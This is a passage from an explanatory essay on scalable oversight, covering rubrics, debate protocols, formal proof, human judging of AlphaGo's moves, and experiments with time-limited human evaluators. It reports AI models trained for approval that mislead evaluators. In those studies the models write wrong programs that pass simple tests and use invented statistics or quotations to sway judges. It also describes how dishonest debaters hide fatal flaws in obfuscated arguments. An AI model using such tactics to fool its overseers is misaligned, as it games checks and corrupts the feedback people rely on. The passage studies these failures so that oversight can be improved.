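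An expert can help judge more outputs in the same time by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output must meet. A pharmacologist could write one line for the hospital, telling evaluators to check that the dose of these antibiotics for very obese patients is based on only part of their body weight. The engineer can apply this without knowing why it matters, and so can an AI judge. Rubrics may also make verdicts more consistent. In *EuroExec*, each question came with a checklist of five to ten requirements, and specialists agreed somewhat more when they ranked outputs by the checklist (0.43) than when they gave their plain preferences.

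Goldfarb and colleagues, who work for or with the evaluation company Forum AI, have turned this into a procedure. They interview senior practitioners about specific AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds, and use the interviews to write standards. Other experts then label examples by those standards, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. In a trial on AI answers about the news, experts judging neutrality had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge matched their consensus with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. On the quality of the sources cited, judges with the standards did much better than frontier models without them. The company was validating its own method in one field, but the findings fit the contrast between Jha's results and those of Kumar and colleagues,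 where AI judges came closer to experts when they had specific questions to answer.

A rubric still covers only what its writers thought of. The pharmacologist's line catches the error about body weight, but the rubric would miss an equally dangerous error about a drug interaction she forgot to mention, and an evaluator relying on it wouldn't know anything was missing. Rubrics also hide disagreement. When Forum AI's experts can't agree on a case even after discussing it in a larger group, they decide by majority vote, and the AI judge learns the majority's answer as the standard.

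Gaps in a rubric matter more when the rubric is used for training. Forum AI keeps its test questions private so that AI companies can't tune their models to them. But a developer who uses a rubric as the reward is tuning the model to it, so experts will have to keep finding mistakes that the rubric doesn't yet cover.

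## When the reasoning is too long or tangled to follow

A dozen individually correct steps in the hospital's code combined to give a wrong dose, and the engineer missed the error because the chain of steps exceeded her reasoning depth, the number of dependent steps an evaluator can reliably follow and check. Steps are dependent when one uses the result of another, so an early mistake undermines every later step that relies on it.

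Length causes trouble even when the steps are easy. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and the evaluator judges each one correctly 99% of the time. If her slips are independent of one another, the chance that she makes none is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

By the same formula, she has a 90% chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake and a 50% chance of getting through 68.

The 13% is her chance of making no slips, not of reaching the right verdict. If one step is wrong, she flags it 99% of the time. But on average she also flags two of the sound steps, and she can't tell these false alarms from the real fault without rechecking. If a second look corrects 99% of her slips, the chance that none remains rises to 0.9999^200, or 98%. So the main difficulty in checking a long argument made of easy steps is the time it takes.

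An argument is tangled when a step looks right by itself but is wrong given several others. Suppose step 150 of the dose calculation is safe only if steps 12, 47 and 90 all used kilograms. The engineer has to keep all four steps in mind to see the fault, and step 150 will look right every time she rereads it alone. Her errors are no longer random, so repeating the check doesn't remove them. She needs a person or tool to put the four steps side by side.

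### Looking longer and still missing the flaw

In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave evaluators as much time as they wanted to list every fault they could find in a summary of a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. People had written some of the summaries to contain a hard-to-detect flaw, and these writers later checked whether the evaluators had found it. Evaluators working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time. Casper and colleagues based their remark about evaluators with unlimited time on this study, although people, not an AI system, wrote the summaries with planted flaws.

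The experiment is better evidence about time than about reasoning depth. Saunders and colleagues told the evaluators to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some flaws may have concerned paragraphs that nobody read. Checking a summary also takes few steps that depend on one another, since it mostly means looking up each claim in the passage. The effect of the criticisms does carry over to longer reasoning. They helped the evaluators find more flaws without taking appreciably more time, because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than searching for one.

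Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected longer reasoning in which experts had labelled the errors. They scored evaluators separately on noticing that a solution was flawed and on describing the flaw. In one set, each program comes with an argument about whether it works. Human experts correctly described the flaw in a faulty argument 60% of the time, and the best of the AI models, all from 2024 and 2025, did so 77% of the time. On the arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the experts scored 26% and the best model 40%.

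A flawed argument is harder to catch when its conclusion is true. If an argument concludes that a working program is broken, an evaluator can run the program, see that it works and then look for the mistake. When the conclusion is true, the evaluator can find the mistake only by following the reasoning. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because Recchia and colleagues had a model decide whether two descriptions of an error matched, and the experts agreed so little with one another that the question may sometimes have had no single answer. Still, most tests of oversight record only whether the final verdict was right, so an evaluator who accepted these flawed arguments would get full marks.

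### How decomposition and debate shorten the check

Decomposition means splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the best-known version, iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions.

Dividing tangled reasoning among several evaluators makes it easier to follow, because each person has less to keep in mind. This works only if someone writes down what each part takes from the others, such as that steps 12, 47 and 90 must pass on kilograms. Even then, evaluators can miss a fault in how the parts fit together. Dividing the work doesn't by itself reduce the errors that come from length. Twenty people who each check ten steps with 99% reliability make, on average, as many mistakes in total as one equally reliable person who checks all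 200.

In debate, one AI system defends an output and another attacks it, and the judge decides only the point on which they end up disagreeing. Suppose the defender claims that all 200 steps of an argument are correct. The attacker says that the error is in the second half, then in the first half of that, and so on. After at most eight halvings, one step is left, and the judge checks only that step. If she is right about single steps 99% of the time, she is therefore right about the whole argument 99% of the time.

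*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the engineer's task. One AI submits a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function and defends the value. The reviewer objects to one call in that trace, which relies on a software library, and the first AI quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can now check the version number and give the verdict without having read the code.

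A mathematical version of this idea measures the judge's effort by how much of the debate she must inspect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that in theory she needs to inspect very little, even for complex questions. All of this assumes that the attacker can find the faulty step, and that the judge recognises the fault instead of siding with the more persuasive debater.

### Judges who lack the text and judges who lack the ability

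In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters how a judge is weaker than the debaters. AI models stood in for the human judges, and the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then a strong model. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, but most of the judges were weaker models. The ninth task used images. The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy answering alone, without the article.

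| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant. Three of the four judges benefited from debate when they lacked the article. Giving them the article helped every judge more than debate did, so their difficulty came from not having the text. When nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate.

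The five tasks with nothing hidden from the judge test both knowledge and reasoning, because some are exam questions and others are logic or arithmetic. One of them, PrOntoQA, isolates reasoning. Each question states a set of invented rules and asks whether a conclusion follows, so it contains every fact the judge needs. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

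Debates about hidden text fail for a different reason. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that when judges couldn't see the story, they most often went wrong because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Better quotations would have corrected those verdicts by giving the judges the missing facts. In the logic debates, the judge had the decisive point and failed to use it. Twelve transcripts with a judge from 2024 are a small sample, but the contrast is what we would expect if missing information and limited reasoning are separate causes.

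Debate has also been compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Debate did better in both groups of text tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, judges were as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent present, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also doubted some right ones.

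Debate has done better in newer experiments on problems where nothing is hidden from the judge, though only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points out of 100 compared with letting the proposer argue alone. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, with a false positive rate 7 to 10 points lower. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

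Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions far less often once a critic was present, relying on its word instead. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and later rounds of argument added nothing, so the debaters in this experiment did not need to narrow a dispute step by step.

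*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, tested a judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. These limits restricted the judge's reasoning without changing its knowledge, which makes this one of the more direct tests of reasoning depth. The weakened judge gained more from an additional round of debate than the normal judge did. It was still less reliable, and the critic sometimes swayed it with invented quotations.

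In the most recent test, debate helped people more than it helped AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technical topics outside their expertise. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while participants who heard from a single adviser showed no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). The 41.3% starting figure is low partly because the researchers led about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, narrowly missing statistical significance. The human participants mainly lacked facts, and each debater's turn was limited to 100 words, so the result supports using debate to help people who lack knowledge of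 a topic. Whether debate lets people check a long argument that they couldn't otherwise follow remains largely untested.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate lets the judge check one step out of 200 because the attacker knows which one is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. They repaired several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could often still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this "obfuscated arguments" problem and thought it might limit amplification as well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had described a milder version, in which a misleading argument takes so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

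In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that the claim is false without revealing the factors, so both debaters know there is an error. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, the other debater has to name an interval that does. Doing so reliably means finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for such numbers, which is why a common form of encryption relies on them. If the other debater guesses wrong, the claim about that interval is true and the dishonest debater wins.

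The judge couldn't give much weight to an attacker who says only that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest attacker could say the same about any sound argument that is too long to read. With prime numbers she could rely on the quick test, but most long arguments have no such test. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary threat to the claim that a short debate gives the same result as checking the full argument.

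The problem may also arise without any dishonesty. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect bad answers with how well they could explain what was wrong with them, and found no clear evidence that the gap closed as the models grew. The 2022 models therefore seemed to detect flaws that they didn't put into words, and a critic with that limitation would lose a debate it should have won.

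One solution is to make the defender write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version of this called debate with cross-examination. The defender commits to a claim about each step in turn, the attacker may object at any point, and the judge settles only the disputed claim. This lets her oversee computations she could never carry out herself. But debate would lose much of its appeal for the hospital's software, because the AI agent would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

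Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate instead changes the attacker's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. In every round, Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent in the direction she named. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly, and Bob's probability is compared with that judgement.

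Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, or by about one point if she hides the flaw again one level down. Alice gets very little reward, and Bob doesn't have to locate the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work this well on average, using not much more computation than Alice.

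The drawback is that an honest Alice can also lose. Bob can attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims, so her argument has to hold up under such doubts. The formal condition, ρ-stability, is that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most do. It would take flaws in a sixth of all the studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument whose 200 steps must all hold, ρ is 200, since a doubt of half a per cent about each step can add up to certainty that one of them fails.

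Halving the long argument repeatedly, as in ordinary debate, brings ρ down to 2 at each split. But the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only

1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With eight rounds this is 1/512, when the last round alone can pay up to 1, so training would have a very faint signal to learn from. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than tightly linked proofs. For an argument that is correct but fragile, it fails on the safe side by rejecting it.

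According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it.

### Formal proof, and what it leaves to people

In mathematics, a program can check the steps of an argument instead of a person. The author writes the theorem and a formal proof in a precise language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks step 200 as reliably as step 1, so the calculation that gave the engineer a 13% chance no longer applies. It can also handle a tangled argument, because it looks up every earlier result that a step uses. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, even if they wanted to mislead.

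AI systems now write more mathematics than specialists can easily read, and some of it is wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues cite 2025 work by Feldman and Karbasi as an example of models producing compelling but false proofs. They expect such errors to become harder to catch as AI agents take on work that is harder to verify.

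In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). To check one of those results, a specialist has to follow the whole argument, whereas a Lean proof lets the specialist concentrate on whether the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove.

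Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning is often quick, but it can go wrong. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a formula containing n − 5 may not mean what a mathematician expects when n is 3. A theorem can also include conditions that nothing satisfies together, in which case any conclusion follows and Lean accepts the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. A statement in an advanced field may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Mathematicians reduce this risk by relying on shared libraries of definitions that many people have already used, but a new concept needs a new definition, which somebody has to read.

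The same method works for software, where a specification takes the place of the theorem. Suppose the hospital asks for a proof that the program never returns a dose above the permitted maximum. A program that always returns zero meets that specification. A better specification would define how the dose depends on weight, age and kidney function, and the proof would fail because of the conversion error that ran through a dozen steps. But if the specification used full body weight for very obese patients, the program could be proved to meet it and still calculate the wrong dose for them. The engineer would have a page to check instead of 3,000 lines, but she would still need a pharmacologist to read it.

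## How professional Go and chess players judged moves stronger than their own

Computer programs now play Go and chess better than the best professionals, so professionals have no stronger human to consult, as a hospital engineer can consult a pharmacologist about a dose. The two games have produced the best record of what happens when experts judge work better than their own.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Professionals commented on every game live, and many later revised their opinions.

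### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this from the fourth line against a stone on the third, but AlphaGo did it from the fifth line against a stone on the fourth. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) cite a saying that the fourth line brings influence over the rest of the board, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which is conventionally considered too much to give away.

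When AlphaGo played the move, one of the match commentators said "I think we're seeing an original move" and checked his screens for a mistake, according to a 2019 exhibition page by the Barbican Centre in London. The English-language commentators were Michael Redmond, who holds the highest professional rank, and Chris Garlock of the American Go Association. The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, later wrote for the Barbican Centre that the move contradicted all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have chosen it.

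In the documentary about the match, Lee is already on a terrace smoking a cigarette when AlphaGo plays the move, as the American Go E-Journal notes in its review. Popular retellings have him walking out in shock. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to the move, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026).

The professionals also had trouble telling who was winning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said at the press conference that the commentators kept changing their minds while AlphaGo's estimate rose steadily through the second half. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes a very even game, but puts Lee more than ten points behind when he resigned. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, and that AlphaGo then built up its advantage almost unnoticed.

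Opinion of move 37 improved quickly once AlphaGo had won. On the day of the game, *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) pointed out that the move had justified some of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves and gained it about ten points of territory. Better evidence came in 2019 from KataGo, a stronger program than the one that played Lee. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But the move affected the game less than its fame suggests. Strong programs now rate the position about the same before and after it, although Hassabis has called it the critical move of the game.

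### What one in ten thousand meant

After the game, DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand, as Google explained after the match. Later accounts are vaguer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes the same figure as the chance of the move "being used", which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that it would work.

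The figure came from a network that DeepMind had trained on human games to predict an expert's next move. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to examine first, and a second network to estimate who would win from the resulting positions. At each step, the search examined the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the predicted probability that an expert would play it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 10,000. An untried move with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.01c, the same as a move with P = 0.1 that the search has already tried 999 times. The search therefore gets round to very unlikely moves eventually, and returns to them if the results look good. As Bailey (2017),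 in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out, the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for such a low probability. She attributes that value to the millions of games AlphaGo had played against itself.

AlphaGo's ability to play move 37 therefore depended largely on what its training rewarded. It was first trained to match human experts, and a program with only that training would almost never have played this shoulder hit. The later stage rewarded AlphaGo only for winning. If DeepMind had instead asked professionals to rate individual moves, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, most would probably have marked move 37 down, and the reward model would have learned to score it low.

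### Move 78

Three days later, Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo had built a large area in the centre. At move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and never recovered. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win.

He had changed his mind by the next day, after going through the game carefully, partly with members of the DeepMind team. He was now convinced that the move "didn't actually work", according to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. A correct reply would have refuted it. IT Brew (2025) reports that DeepMind's team looked for a bug and found none, and that one member said the only bug was Lee's ingenuity.

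Google gives the same one in ten thousand probability of a human playing move 78. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had rated the move as vanishingly unlikely, which suggests that it had spent little of its search on the replies. If so, AlphaGo's predictions, which were trained on human games, made it overlook a dangerous move in the fourth game, after almost making it overlook a good one in the second.

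At least one commentator suspected that a sound move was a mistake, and Redmond at first praised an unsound move as brilliant. The results of the games corrected the first error but encouraged the second. A win shows that one player's moves were better over the whole game, and Lee's 78th move could be unsound and still lead to a win because AlphaGo's 79th was worse.

A move in the fifth game is harder to classify. AlphaGo, now playing White, let a group of its stones die on the left side, although commentators had already found a way for it to cause Black serious trouble. Fan writes in *Game 5* that the choice looked foolish to anyone seeking the best move, yet AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, and AlphaGo won. Fan concedes that the program may have missed a chance to settle the game immediately. The choice could have missed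 that chance and still been sound, because AlphaGo was trained to win, not to win by as much as possible. But AlphaGo's estimate can't prove that the choice was sound, since its estimate had also been high in the fourth game before move 78.

Fan adds that professionals regard judgement as the hardest part of Go, especially weighing what each side gains and loses in a local exchange. This is a different problem from reasoning depth, because a player could follow the likely sequences after move 37 without much trouble and still not know whether the resulting position was good.

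### Grandmasters and chess engines

Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, IBM's computer Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) traces the move to a software bug that made the computer choose at random. Silver writes that Kasparov's team took it as a sign that the machine was calculating extraordinarily far ahead. Evaluators who believe a system is stronger than they are can mistake its errors for good moves, as well as overlook its insights.

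*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines whether top players can learn to understand moves stronger than their own. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for concepts, meaning patterns that affect which move it chooses. They kept concepts that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

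Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, along with the continuations it had calculated. Finally they chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The study had only four players, and some of the gain may come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could improve by learning what the program tends to play without understanding why those moves are good. And because the researchers discarded concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn, the test covers only knowledge they already had reason to think could be taught. Still, after instruction from AlphaZero, the grandmasters did better on positions they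 had never seen, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

### How professional Go changed

Song Taegon, a Korean professional who commented on AlphaGo's 2016 match, said after the fourth game that players were rethinking moves they had previously considered bad. One was an early invasion of the corner at the point where the two third lines cross. Teachers had long advised against it in the opening because the usual continuation gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it took the corner and gave away less. Baker and Fan report that by April 2017 at least one professional had tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had also won a tournament game with AlphaGo's version of a famously complicated corner sequence.

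*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used a strong program to compare the winning chances after the player's choice with those after the program's choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after programs overtook people. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

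A player who has memorised a program's opening moves will also score well on this measure, so playing better moves doesn't prove that a player understands the game better. But the spread of new moves fits what the professionals described. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, said that AlphaGo had made players feel that no move was impossible.

### Losing to odd strategies

The programs misjudge some positions too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though it played Go badly by normal standards. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones.

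The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. People rarely beat such programs any other way. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported one grandmaster's series win as a first. The weakness has also been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them, mostly with variations on the same encirclement.

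An evaluator who always deferred to KataGo would judge most positions better than she could alone. But in these positions, an ordinary player can see that the ring of stones is about to be captured and that KataGo's estimate is badly wrong. This weakness doesn't show up in KataGo's record against professionals, because they don't normally play that way. A system trained to win an AI judge's approval may find such positions by itself, as the opponent trained against KataGo did.

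### Why the players could recover

Professionals corrected many of their errors within days, and the rest within a few years. This was easier because each game ended within hours and fixed rules determined the winner, whether or not anyone understood the moves. Redmond could also return to the exact position before move 78 and try other replies. Later, anyone could analyze the game with a program stronger than both players.

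The programs matter more than the quick results because one game is weak evidence about a single move. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 800 games from the same position. No professional has time to play that many, but a program can play them against itself.

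Most outputs that evaluators judge lack at least one of these features. A computer program that must pass a fixed set of tests comes close to a game of Go, and a formal proof comes closer. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether a business plan succeeded, and its results may come years later or go unrecorded. For medical advice or a new research direction, there is usually no stronger system whose judgement has already proved reliable. The hospital could compare two versions of its dosing software by using them on different wards, but that would take months, and some patients would get the worse version.

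## When there is too little time for each output

Michael Redmond needed an extra day to see that Lee Sedol's 78th move didn't work. Most evaluators get far less time. For example, the hospital engineer had twenty minutes for a review that needed an afternoon.

The amount of human time available to judge one output varies widely. The specialists behind *EuroExec* took five hours over six business answers. Labelling for training usually goes much faster. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that its annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers.

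### Three minutes for a story and ten for a program

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judge a model's outputs under time limits when the model has been trained to win approval. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers could check every verdict because people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers and written the full sets of tests.

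The 35 reading evaluators were experienced native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each one.

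The models had 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the researchers trained them with three rewards. One reward model, specific to the reading task, was trained on earlier human verdicts on arguments of the same kind. A general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The third reward went to programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average.

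| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The reading evaluators' error rate was already close to the 50% of a coin toss before training, and with the task-specific reward it ended up above 50%.

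The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, but the errors in its outputs were harder to spot. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes both times. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which a reader can spot in seconds. The trained model's arguments were consistent and their fallacies subtler. In one case, invented economic statistics persuaded an evaluator to accept a wrong answer about open-access publishing.

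Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training they could pass all three to five. One of these later programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

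The experiment had no group with more time, so we can't tell how many of these errors an extra hour would have prevented. Time pressure probably contributed, since the passages came from QuALITY, whose stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time participants had, and those with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. But among them, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people who had no model. The researchers advise caution about such small differences, but one plausible explanation is that people relied on the model instead of using their extra time.

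### A replication that came out the other way

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They found that the code had cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model in training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story. Under these conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so the easiest way for it to get a higher reward is to make its answers sound correct.

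With the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. Shortening the stories therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they did not test the newer model and the reasoning separately.

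Wen and colleagues said that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators with limited time can't check a long article either. This is a fair defence of a reward model that never sees the story, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers sees only a tenth of it. A developer would normally let the system read the document it has to discuss.

The replication included no human evaluators and did not rerun the programming experiment. In that experiment, the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The human verdicts still show that people given a few minutes accept many wrong answers from a model whose training favoured persuasion, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

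Studies with other designs support the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that paltering (misleading someone with selected true statements) became more harmful to evaluators' decisions after RLHF. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which an AI judge passed more and more outputs during training while their true accuracy stayed flat. That judge wasn't short of time, so approval can rise faster than correctness even without time pressure.

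Zhou also tested a defence in which an AI judge works out its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it reasoned step by step with the answer in front of it. The method works only as well as the judge can do the task. It also takes people more time, because solving a problem usually takes longer than reading somebody's solution. The engineer can't write her own version of the dosing software in twenty minutes.

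### Quality for each hour of human time

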